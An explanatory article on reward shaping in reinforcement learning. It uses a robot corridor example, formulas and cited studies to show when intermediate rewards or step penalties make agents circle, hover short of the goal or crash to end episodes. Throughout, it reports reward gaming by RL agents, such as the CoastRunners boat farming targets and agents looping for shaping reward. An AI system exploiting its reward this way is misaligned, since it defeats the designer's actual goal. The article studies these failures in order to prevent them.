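# Reward shaping near a goal: how to keep agents from collecting intermediate rewards instead of finishing

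## What shaped rewards are, and when waiting pays more than finishing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to speed up learning. These usually mark progress, so that a robot earns a little for getting closer to its target as well as for arriving. Shaping often works, but if the intermediate rewards are large enough, or continue for long enough, a robot that never arrives collects more than one that does. Training then produces a robot that drives in circles or stops just short of the target.

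### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. One example is a small robot in a corridor of four squares, with a charging dock just past the fourth. The state is the square where the robot stands. Its actions are to move one square forward or one square back, though from the first square it can only go forward. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always go forward" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". An episode is one run from the first square to the dock. The dock is a terminal state, so the episode ends there and no reward or penalty follows. This is why an agent can miss out on reward by finishing.

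Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for docking and no reward for anything else. This is the task reward, which expresses what the designer wants done. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training pushes the policy towards the highest expected return. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for each step of delay. If γ = 0.99, a robot that drives straight to the dock and arrives on its fourth move, three steps after the first, has a return of 0.99³ × 100, or about 97. A robot that delays for a hundred steps before setting off gets about 36. With γ = 1, later rewards aren't discounted, so both get 100.

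Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when an episode never ends. A reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

### Why designers add rewards along the way

The corridor has a sparse reward, meaning that almost every step earns no reward. A robot that moves at random takes only 16 steps on average to reach the dock, but in a corridor of a hundred squares it takes 10,000. Until it first docks, it has no evidence that one policy is better than another. Tasks are even harder when the agent must do several things in the right order. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal were succeeding in 2.3% of episodes at the end of 3,000 episodes of training, compared with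 100% for agents trained with a reward that a person had designed and tuned to guide them.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar gain in speed on a simulated two-joint arm that had to move its fingertip to a target. They compared three reward designs over 30 training runs each, and the agents learned fastest with a guiding reward, which penalized distance from the target and added 1 for each step inside it. But they also warn that guiding rewards reflect the designer's idea of how to do the task and can bias the agent's final behavior.

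Shaping can also make agents reach the goal less often. In another grid world that Wang and colleagues tried, a set of four connected rooms, agents reached the goal in 27.2% of episodes without shaping and 17.7% with the hand-designed reward. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes every added shaping component as one more thing for the policy to exploit, and sparse rewards as harder to exploit because they leave fewer degrees of freedom.

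### Rewards that pay for going in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In their first attempts, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a reward whenever it headed for the goal, with no penalty for turning back. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

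On a circle of that size, with the goal far off, half of each lap brings the bicycle up to 40 to 100 metres nearer to the goal and earns reward throughout. The other half undoes that progress without a penalty, so the agent can collect the same reward again on the next lap. Collecting intermediate rewards repeatedly instead of completing the task is called farming.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the end, the same layout as the robot's corridor. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last one, into the goal, which gives 100. There is no discounting. Going straight to the goal takes three ordinary moves and the final one, for a return of 97. Now the designer, hoping to speed up learning, adds 3 for every ordinary move in the right direction, so a forward move gives +2 and a backward move still gives −1. The direct route now returns 106, but one step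 forward and one step back add 1 to the return and leave the agent where it started. An agent that makes this loop once before finishing gets 107, one that makes it fifty times gets 156, and the return can grow without limit. There is no best policy, because any plan to finish earns less than the plan that finishes one loop later. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential, a number assigned to each state that measures how promising it is.

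Agents can farm rewards even when nobody has added a shaping reward for training. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the score itself rewards hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race.

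This mistake still occurs. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward code for DoorKey-8×8, and one version gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting these rewards, and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes.

### From circling to hovering

The loop that earns intermediate rewards can be very short. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of a robot footballer that gets a reward for reaching the ball as well as for scoring. The accumulated reward for touching the ball can exceed the reward for a goal, and then the robot vibrates against the ball and never shoots. In the shortest loop, the agent stands still. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long tasks from visual input, treats that case formally. It calls a progress reward "loop-neutral" if the rewards around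 every closed loop add up to zero. A reward equal to the agent's current progress score at every step is not loop-neutral, because staying at the same score is a one-step loop that earns a reward.

Circling and hovering are arithmetically the same fault, but they come from different mistakes in the reward. Circling comes from rewarding a change of state without penalizing its reversal. The bicycle was rewarded for approaching the goal, and would have received nothing for standing still. Hovering comes from rewarding the agent for being in a certain state, such as near the target or facing it. The agent then stays just short of the goal because waiting there has a higher return than finishing. Penalizing retreat fixes the bicycle's circling, but it doesn't fix the hovering caused by a bonus for being close.

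*Sight Over Site* (2025), a paper on inspection robots, describes a case of hovering. The robot had to reach a position from which it could observe a target, within 100 steps and without collisions. Part of its reward grew as it turned to face the target, and the robot exploited this by staying where it was and keeping itself aligned. The paper added a penalty for remaining within a small neighbourhood for more than three consecutive steps. This discourages standing still, but the robot is still rewarded for alignment and could in principle keep collecting that reward by moving in a slow loop slightly wider than the neighbourhood.

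### The finish-or-wait test

Whether hovering pays is a matter of comparing two numbers. Put the robot in the fourth square, beside the dock, and give it a third action, staying put. Let G be the return it can expect from finishing now, and let h be what it nets per step by waiting, with task reward and shaping reward taken together. If it finishes, it gets G and nothing afterwards, since the dock is a terminal state. If it waits for ever, it gets h + γh + γ²h + …, which is h/(1−γ). Waiting therefore wins when

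h/(1−γ) > G.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.5 for every step it spends next to the dock and 20 for docking, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Waiting next to the dock forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so the robot gets a higher return by staying where it is than by docking.

Could it do better by waiting for a while and then docking? Waiting n steps and then finishing has a return of (1−γⁿ) × h/(1−γ) + γⁿ × G. This is a weighted average of the value of waiting for ever and the value of finishing now, and the weight shifts towards waiting as n grows. If waiting wins, each further step of it raises the return. If finishing wins, each step of delay lowers it. There is no compromise in the middle, as the figures for h = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 show:

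| Steps of waiting before docking | Return if docking is worth 20 | Return if docking is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 59.9 |
| 10 | 22.9 | 59.0 |
| 100 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
| never docks | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The condition can also be written as h > (1−γ) × G. At γ = 0.99, a waiting reward only has to exceed a hundredth of the prize to keep the agent from finishing. With a prize of 20, the break-even point is 0.2 per step, which many designers would think too small to matter. Raising γ so that the agent takes account of a distant goal also multiplies the value of waiting next to it. With the same 0.5 per step, waiting is worth 5 at γ = 0.9 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

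For circling, h is the average net reward per step around the loop. Klassen's loop earns 1 in two steps, so h is 0.5 again, and at γ = 0.99 shuttling back and forth is worth about 50. (The exact figure for an agent beside the goal is 49, because the backward step comes first.) The goal is worth 100, so the agent finishes. Above about γ = 0.995, shuttling is worth more than finishing, so an experimenter could test this reward at 0.99, see nothing wrong, and then get a shuttling agent at 0.999. The same calculation applies to the reward of 0.02 per forward step in DoorKey. Wang and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, so an agent that moved forward on every step would collect up to 2 in the long run. It would collect somewhat less if it had to spend steps turning, but the reward is still large enough to compete with a goal worth 1.

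The test is hardest to pass when the last step gives no more reward than any other. This happens in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A classifier is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for steps that pass as the expert's. In one common version, this reward can never be negative. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, analyze this reward with an ideal classifier, which gives R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the end, finishing earns a reward of R. The agent can instead make a wrong move for 0, make a right one for R, and repeat, which is worth γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1−γ²). This exceeds R whenever γ is greater than 1 − γ², that is, above about 0.618. Nearly everyone trains with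 a higher γ. As expected, agents with the always-positive reward failed to complete the tasks in their grid-world experiments.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had reached the same conclusion from an example with three states, in which the expert goes from the first to the second and from there to the goal. At γ = 0.99, this direct route has a higher return than a route with one detour back to the first state only if the reward for the expert's first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last step. A fully trained classifier gives the first step about 63% of the last step's reward. The paper describes agents that never attempt the task and instead move in loops or take tiny actions that keep them close to the expert's path.

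G is the expected return from finishing, including any penalties on the last step, so it can be negative. Suppose that docking earns a reward of 20, but one attempt in four ends with the robot hitting the wall, which brings a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. Then G = 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10. Waiting is now better even at h = 0, so the robot stops short of the dock without any shaping reward. In a version of the bicycle problem from Parr's lecture, the designer adds a reward for staying balanced, which raises h, and turning towards the goal carries some risk, which lowers G. An agent that maximises its return may then ride in circles.

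This reasoning applies only if finishing ends the rewards. In the guided version of the arm task that Vasan and colleagues used, an episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever the agent does, and every step inside the target gives a reward of 1. The agent therefore loses nothing by arriving and has no reason to hold back. A step penalty, which is a fixed amount subtracted at each step until the episode ends, can make h negative, and the test still holds in that case.

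### Paying more for the finish

The usual first remedy is to raise the reward for finishing, which only requires changing one number. In the running example, any finishing reward above 50 makes docking the better choice. At 60, every step of delay loses reward, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

That number depends on the other settings. If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the bonus has to exceed 500, and if the waiting reward doubles, the bonus has to double too. Parr calls careful balancing of the rewards a possible cure but adds that it is tricky in practice. The inequality also assumes that the agent already knows the return of each policy. An agent that has never docked has no estimate of the bonus, whether it is 60 or 6,000, but it receives the reward for waiting on its first visit to the fourth square. If training settles on hovering before the robot has reached the dock by chance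 a few times, a larger bonus makes no difference. Such early settling is more likely on the tasks that needed shaping in the first place.

A very large bonus also distorts the rest of the behaviour. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on agents that act with incomplete information, reports that an agent may do nothing if the reward is too small and may ignore important aspects of the problem if it is too large. Discounting is one way the second problem can arise. At γ = 0.99, arriving ten steps sooner is worth about 9.6% of the bonus. A robot might be able to save ten steps by scraping along a wall, at a penalty of 20. With a bonus of 60, the time saved is worth less than 6, so the robot would go round. With a bonus of 1,000, it is worth about 96, so the robot would scrape the wall.

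Without discounting, a larger bonus no longer makes the agent finish promptly. Suppose γ = 1 and the episode has a time limit of T steps. An agent that waits n steps and then finishes gets nh + G. Each extra step of waiting adds h without changing G, so for any positive h the best plan is to wait T − 1 steps and finish on the last one. With h = 0.5 and a limit of 100 steps, this plan earns 49.5 more than docking at once, whether the bonus is 20 or 20,000. The bonus determines only whether the agent finishes at all, which requires G to exceed h. A penalty for running out of time doesn't make the agent finish promptly either, because an agent that finishes on the last step avoids it.

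In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) built a minimal task with this kind of solution, which they call the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a state where staying gives a reward of 0. It can jump once, for a reward of 1, into a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. The best policy is to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot identify the last step, and Pardo and colleagues say its best policy is to stay in place. They saw something similar in a simulated locomotion task with γ = 1, where an agent that could not observe the remaining time learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for not falling over.

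An agent that does have a clock will leave itself a small margin if docking can fail. Suppose that each attempt succeeds nine times in ten, that a failed attempt earns no reward and leaves the robot where it was, and that waiting still earns 0.5 per step. The best plan is to start trying when three steps remain if the bonus is 100, and when five remain if it is 10,000.

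## Charging the agent for every step until it reaches the goal

A constant step penalty reduces the reward for waiting, which a larger reward for finishing leaves unchanged. The penalty subtracts the same amount c from the agent's reward at every step until the agent reaches the goal and the episode ends. This design is common when one agent has to learn to reach many different goals. *DISCOVER* (2025), a paper on training such agents, uses a reward of −1 for every step outside the goal and ends the episode on arrival.

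With γ = 0.99, the robot that earns 0.5 for each step beside the dock and 20 for docking could collect 50 by waiting forever. With a step penalty of c = 0.6, each step of waiting nets −0.1, so waiting forever is worth −10, while docking still brings 19.4. At this discount factor, any c above about 0.3 makes docking the better choice. Once c exceeds 0.5, every step of waiting loses reward, so docking is better at any discount factor. A robot that used to dock just before the time limit now docks at once, because without discounting, n steps of waiting change the return by n × (0.5 − c), which is negative when c exceeds 0.5.

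Without a shaping reward, a trip of n steps that each cost c has a total discounted cost of c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). This grows with n, so the shortest route has the highest return, and never arriving costs more than even the longest detour. The guarantee depends on the step cost being the same everywhere. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, where the cost of a step rises from 1 in the first state to 5 in the last one before the goal. At γ = 0.9, staying in the first state forever costs 10 and walking to the goal costs 11.4, so the best policy is to stay. At γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and walking costs 13.1, so the best policy is to walk to the goal.

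A designer can penalize every step and still guide the agent. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) used an optimization program to compute a separate reward for each state, aiming to speed up learning. The rewards for intermediate states were all negative, which keeps those states from being more attractive than the goal.

### What a constant does to the best policy

Subtracting the same number from every reward can change what an agent should do. Suppose the designer adds a constant k to every reward, where a negative k is a step penalty. This adds k(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ) to the return of an episode of N steps. If no episode ever ends, every policy gains k/(1−γ), so their ranking stays the same. If some policies end the episode sooner than others, a positive k favours long episodes and a negative k favours short ones.

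Suppose docking earns a reward of 20 and every other step earns 0. If we add 0.5 to every reward, docking at once returns 20.5 and waiting forever returns 50, so the best policy changes from docking to waiting. If the episode instead continued after docking, with the parked robot still collecting 0.5 per step, docking would return 70, which is 20 more than waiting, the same gap as before we added the 0.5.

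A step penalty therefore has no effect in a task that never ends. Georgiev and colleagues consider a robot that returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and has to minimize its average penalty per step. If every step has a penalty of 1, the average is 1 whatever the robot does. A bonus for each arrival restores the incentive to reach the goal, but they show that the bonus has to lie within certain limits. If it is too small, a loop away from the goal with low penalties can be better than arriving, and if it is too large, a short route with high penalties can become preferable to the best one.

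The sign of the reward also matters for an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes expected reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that such an agent avoids actions that lead to certain death if rewards are never negative, and takes such an action whenever it can if all rewards are negative. Death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever, so shifting the whole range of rewards across zero reverses the behaviour.

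### Penalizing actions or rewarding only the goal

A designer who wants the shortest route can either give a reward of 1 at the goal and use discounting, or give a penalty of 1 for each action. Both make the shortest route optimal, but the time an agent takes to find the goal for the first time can differ enormously between them. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved this in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* for Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state. In the version they studied, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

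If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the estimates stay at zero until the agent gets there. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) points out that the agent does not even remember which actions it has tried, so it wanders at random. The average number of steps it needs can then grow exponentially with the number of states. In the robot's corridor, where a wrong move sets it back one square, random movement is merely slow. If every wrong move sent the robot back to the first square, it would need twenty correct moves in a row to cross a corridor of twenty squares, which takes about 2.1 million random steps on average.

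With a penalty of 1 per action, the estimate for an action drops to −1 after the first try. Untried actions stay at 0, so the agent tries one of those the next time it visits the state. The penalties therefore record where it has been. Koenig shows that the number of steps to the goal then grows at worst with the cube of the number of states, provided that actions have predictable effects and the agent can't get stuck. No method that starts without knowledge can guarantee slower growth. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* gives an example with n states where any such method may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for twenty states.

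The same improvement is possible without a penalty. If the goal is worth 1 and the estimates start at 1 instead of 0, the agent lowers its estimate for each action that disappoints and again turns to untried ones. According to Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's *Reward function and initial values*, the agent's early behavior depends on how the starting estimates compare with r/(1−γ), where r is the reward for an ordinary step. Estimates above this threshold lead to systematic exploration, estimates equal to it to random movement, and estimates below it to "moving round in circles", because places the agent has already visited look better than new ones. With a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the threshold is −100, so estimates of zero are well above it. With a reward of 0.5 per step, the threshold is +50, and the same estimates make the agent circle before it has learned anything about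 the goal.

These results apply to agents that store each estimate separately. A neural network shares what it learns between similar states, so a penalty in one state also lowers the estimates for others, and the estimates become a less precise record of past visits.

With discounting, a step penalty can also favour a plan that may never reach the goal. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied environments with traps, such as staircases for indoor robots. Without discounting, the plan with the highest expected return under a step penalty always reaches the goal if that is possible. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and can choose between a safe route of 200 steps and a 10-step shortcut past a staircase. If it falls, it stays there and receives the penalty forever, for a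 discounted total of 100. The total for the safe route is 87. Even if the robot falls four times out of five on the shortcut, the expected total is only 82.

### A penalty of 1 per step against guiding rewards

Vasan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the step penalty on robots. They began with the simulated two-joint arm described earlier, in an easy version and a hard one with a smaller target. They tried the guiding reward and two alternatives. The contact reward gives 1 for each step the fingertip is inside the target and 0 otherwise. What they call the minimum-time formulation gives −1 on every step and ends the episode when the fingertip reaches the target at almost zero speed.

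The minimum-time agents learned more slowly than the other two, and less consistently from run to run, but their final policies were better. In tests of all 90 trained policies, they reached the target about three times as fast on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one, and stayed inside it for longer. When Vasan and colleagues scored them with the guiding reward, which they had never received in training, they matched the guided agents on the easy task and beat them on the hard one. The guided and contact agents did poorly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to come to rest at the target.

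However, the experiment changes two things at once. The minimum-time agents were penalized for each step and also had to stop at the target to end the episode, while the other agents had no such condition. Part of the advantage may come from this stricter definition of success. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent that only has to arrive has no incentive to slow down or stay. It requires the agent to match the goal for several steps in a row, so passing through the target doesn't count. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) also sets a speed limit at the target in its version of the arm task, where the agent loses 1 per step plus a small penalty for large movements. It also reports that a standard formula for improving the policy is biased when the agent's own behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, and that agents trained with a corrected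 formula learned faster.

Vasan and colleagues then used the same reward of −1 per step to train four real robots from camera images, with five training runs per robot. Every robot learned its task. Training took about 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience, not counting resets and battery charging.

| Robot and task | Time limit in steps | Goal hits per 20,000 steps before training | Training steps |
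|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | 150 | 13.0 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm: move its fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 150 | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create mobile robot: drive to a green sticky note | 333 | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector mobile robot: find its charger | 300 | 11.0 | 160,000 |

They also trained policies on the two arms with a guiding reward. The minimum-time policies stayed on the target longer than these but were only marginally faster, so the large gain in speed from the simulations did not carry over to the arms. A later paper on an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared a guiding reward with −1 per step, using five training runs for each. Both rewards included 100 for reaching the target. The agents with the constant penalty learned more slowly but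 ended up equally good. In all these experiments, the penalty slowed training. Whether it also gives a better policy probably depends on how much the guiding reward distorts the task.

### Whether an untrained agent can find the goal

An agent that receives a reward of −1 on every step gets no useful signal until an episode ends, so it first has to reach the goal by chance a few times. Vasan and colleagues counted how often untrained agents reached the goal within 20,000 steps and found that this count predicted how well they later learned. The count depends strongly on the time limit after which the experimenter moves the agent to a new starting position. If the limit is short, the agent may not have time to reach the goal, and if it is long, the agent can spend thousands of steps stuck in an unpromising place. An untrained Franka arm reached its goal 13.0 times on average with a limit of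 150 steps, but 7.8 times with a limit of 750.

Their rule of thumb is that ten hits in 20,000 steps are enough. The agent learns from random batches of 256 remembered steps, so at that rate about one batch in eight contains a hit. That figure would change with the batch size. The robot experiments test the rule only above the threshold, where all four robots learned. The evidence that too few hits lead to failure comes from the simulations, where changing the time limit changed the number of hits, and learning got better or worse with it.

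Vastola and Rajan (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*. They solved a simple mathematical model of an agent that learns to move to a target and gets most of its reward for where it ends up. Learning time in the model depends on the probability of hitting the target, and the number of steps in an episode hardly matters. If the agent's first attempts land a distance d away, measured in units of the effective target size, learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d². Increasing d from four to five makes learning more than fifty times slower. The agent receives a reward near the target instead of a penalty for each step, so the model doesn't confirm the threshold of ten hits, but it explains why a modest difference in early luck can decide whether learning succeeds.

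In this model, the effective target size includes the spread of the agent's random movements, so a larger target and more exploration both help the agent reach the goal. Vasan and colleagues used a larger target in a demonstration with the two arms, starting with a loose success threshold and tightening it during training.

### Ending the episode by failing

A step penalty gives an agent a reason to end the episode in any way it can, including by crashing. If hitting a wall ends the episode with no extra penalty, a robot that loses 1 point per step and gains nothing for docking gets its highest return by hitting the nearest wall. The minimum-time tasks of Vasan and colleagues avoid this because only reaching the goal ends an episode. When time runs out, the experimenter moves the robot to a new start, but the target stays the same and the step penalties keep adding up, along with a penalty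 for the reset. If the limit is 100 steps and the reset penalty is 20, a robot that times out three times and then arrives after 25 steps has a return of −385.

The same effect occurs in imitation learning, even though nobody chooses the rewards by hand. The always-positive reward described earlier makes agents put off finishing, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that it can also make a bad imitation method look good. They trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated robot that earns a bonus for each step it stays up, using a classifier that had learned nothing and gave every step the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, but it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The reward only encouraged the agent to stay in the episode, which is most of the task in Hopper.

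Another common formula always gives a negative reward. It suits tasks in which the agent should finish quickly, but it cannot give a bonus for survival, so training collapses in environments that need one. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, however, the classifier easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

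They trace both biases to the assumption that nothing follows the end of an episode, which gives the end a value of zero. That is a bad outcome if the other rewards are positive and a good one if they are negative. In their method, the classifier also learns a reward for the state of having finished, and the agent's return includes this reward for all later steps. They tested it on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward, the agent learned quickly when this correction was included but failed completely without it, even with 600 demonstrations.

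*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that exposes this bias. In both tasks, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that tends to end episodes early does well when steps give −1 and badly when they give +1, and the reverse is true of an algorithm that tends to prolong them. A good score on only one of the tasks may therefore just reflect the algorithm's bias.

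A designer who sets rewards by hand can get the same effect as the learned correction by setting the crash penalty to at least c/(1−γ), the total discounted penalty the agent would receive if the step penalty c continued forever after the crash.

### How large the penalty can be

The penalty has to be large enough to make waiting worse than finishing, and small enough that the agent loses less by making the trip than by crashing. The earlier robot earns 20 for docking but crashes in one attempt in four and loses 100, so each attempt has an expected loss of 10. Let F be this expected loss on the last step, K the loss from a deliberate crash, and d the number of steps before the last one.

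Waiting forever adds up to a discounted penalty of c/(1−γ), so the robot attempts to dock only if c > (1−γ)F. At γ = 0.99, c must exceed 0.1 per step. This threshold is the same at every distance, because a robot that starts far from the dock faces the same choice once it gets there. Matignon and colleagues derive the same condition.

The upper limit comes from the start of the trip. Driving to the dock costs c(1−γᵈ)/(1−γ) for the ordinary steps and γᵈF for the last one, and the sum has to stay below K. The usable range is therefore

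(1−γ)F < c < (1−γ)(K − γᵈF)/(1−γᵈ).

For a start 50 steps away, γ⁵⁰ is about 0.605. The ordinary steps cost 39.5c and the last one 6.05, so 39.5c has to be less than 93.95, and c less than about 2.4. The robot finishes if the penalty is between 0.1 and 2.4. Below that range it waits, and above it drives into a wall. Longer trips lower the upper limit:

| Steps before the last one | Highest penalty at γ = 0.99 (lowest: 0.1) | Highest penalty at γ = 0.999 (lowest: 0.01) |
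|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

With discounting, the range never closes completely as long as the penalty for a crash is larger than the penalty for the last step. As trips get longer, the upper limit approaches (1−γ)K, which is 1 in the first column and 0.1 in the second. Without discounting, the upper limit is (K − F)/d, which keeps falling, from 1.8 at 50 steps to 0.18 at 500.

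The limit for very long trips is also the safer one to use for short trips, because an untrained robot hasn't learned the way. Suppose c = 2 and the dock is 50 steps away. A robot that drives straight there gets a total penalty of about 85, which is less than the 100 for a crash. But a robot that wanders for thousands of steps gets nearly 200, so early in training crashing is better than wandering, and the robot may learn to crash before it ever finds the dock. With c below 1, even a robot that never arrives gets a total penalty of less than 100, so a crash is always worse. In this example, a penalty between 0.1 and 1 per step is safe at any distance and at any stage of training.

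Published rewards can lie close to these limits. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) uses −1 per step, −10 for coming within 5 cm of an obstacle and −100 for leaving the permitted area. It avoids distance-based rewards because they penalize the roundabout manoeuvres such robots need to line up with a goal. If leaving the area ended the episode, the step penalty of 1 would be exactly at the long-trip limit for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, a manoeuvre of more than about 100 steps would be penalized more than driving out of the area.

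Raising the crash penalty helps less than one might expect, because it also increases the expected loss from trying to dock. If the crash penalty doubles to 200, that loss rises from 10 to 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 20 = 35. The safe range for the step penalty moves from 0.1–1 to 0.35–2, so its highest value is now less than six times its lowest, down from ten times. Making the last step less risky widens the range at the lower end without changing the long-trip limit.

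The calculation also assumes that the agent receives the same penalty at every step until it reaches the goal. *A Simulation Pipeline to Facilitate Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) removes the time penalty once the robot is close to the goal, to encourage it to get there, so c is zero where the lower limit applies.

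## Why a penalty that shrinks near the goal can make an agent stop short

Removing the penalty close to the goal is an extreme case of a graded penalty. A graded penalty is a step penalty whose size depends on the state, and it is usually smaller nearer the goal. In the simplest version, the penalty equals the distance to the goal. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trains a simulated robot arm with this penalty and some other reward terms. The arm loses 0.4 on a step ending 0.4 m from its target and 0.1 on a step ending 0.1 m away.

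Unlike a constant penalty, a graded one changes with every move, so the agent can learn at once whether it is heading the right way. It also encourages precision, since an arm that is 2 cm off gets a larger penalty than one that is 1 cm off.

Grading can speed up learning considerably. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tested a corridor of 60 squares with a subgoal every three squares. The agent learned more slowly with a reward of −0.7 at every subgoal and −1 elsewhere than it did with no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) divided the states of a task into tiers, with a smaller penalty in each better tier. In three grid worlds shown to the agent as images, it learned faster with three tiers than with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 1 at the goal.

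In the charging robot's four-square corridor, a penalty proportional to the distance from the dock is harmless. Every step forward succeeds and reduces the penalty, so an agent that keeps moving loses less on each later step than one that stands still, and it loses nothing after it arrives. The penalty can make an agent stop short when the last step is risky, or when the route to the goal passes through places with a higher penalty.

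### A risky last step

Suppose the robot is penalized 0.1 times its distance from the dock at each step, with γ = 0.99. It can safely come within 0.5 of the dock, but the last step has a 10% chance of a crash, which carries a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. The expected penalty for finishing is therefore 10. Staying at distance 0.5 brings a penalty of 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. The robot stops short, even though it gets no positive reward for waiting, because the total penalty for waiting forever is smaller than the expected penalty for finishing.

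The incentive to finish depends on the penalty at the last safe position. A robot that loses 2 per step at distance 20 still hovers at 0.5, because it incurs the large penalty only on the way in. If it could safely approach to 0.1, it would lose only 1 in total by holding there. A stricter success threshold can therefore weaken the incentive to finish, because it lets the robot hold closer to the dock. A penalty that shrinks faster also weakens the incentive. If the robot lost 0.1 times the square of the distance per step, it would lose 2.5 instead of 5 by holding at 0.5.

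Raising the discount factor discourages hovering here, although it encourages waiting when the agent earns a bonus for it. At γ = 0.999, holding at 0.5 adds up to a discounted penalty of 50, so the robot docks. A designer who lowers γ to make training more stable could cause hovering in a task that had none.

One solution is a floor, a minimum penalty that applies however close the robot is. With a floor of 0.2 per step, the total penalty for holding is 20, so the robot finishes. Any floor above 0.1 would be enough, the same threshold as for a constant penalty with the same expected loss on the last step. A success bonus also works. The robot receives it nine times in ten, so a bonus B makes finishing better if 0.9B − 10 > −5, or B is above about 5.6.

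### A wall between the agent and the goal

Now suppose that the last step is safe but a wall stands between the robot and the dock. The robot is at a straight-line distance of 1 from the dock, and staying there brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, or 10 in total after discounting. Going around the wall puts the robot at an average distance of 5, where the penalty is 0.5 per step. The total penalty for a 20-step detour is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01, or about 9.1, so the robot takes it. For a 30-step detour the total is about 13.0, so the robot stays behind the wall. The longest detour it will take is 22 steps.

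More generally, if the robot can hold at distance x or take a detour of n steps at an average distance D, the detour is better when

D(1 − γⁿ) < x.

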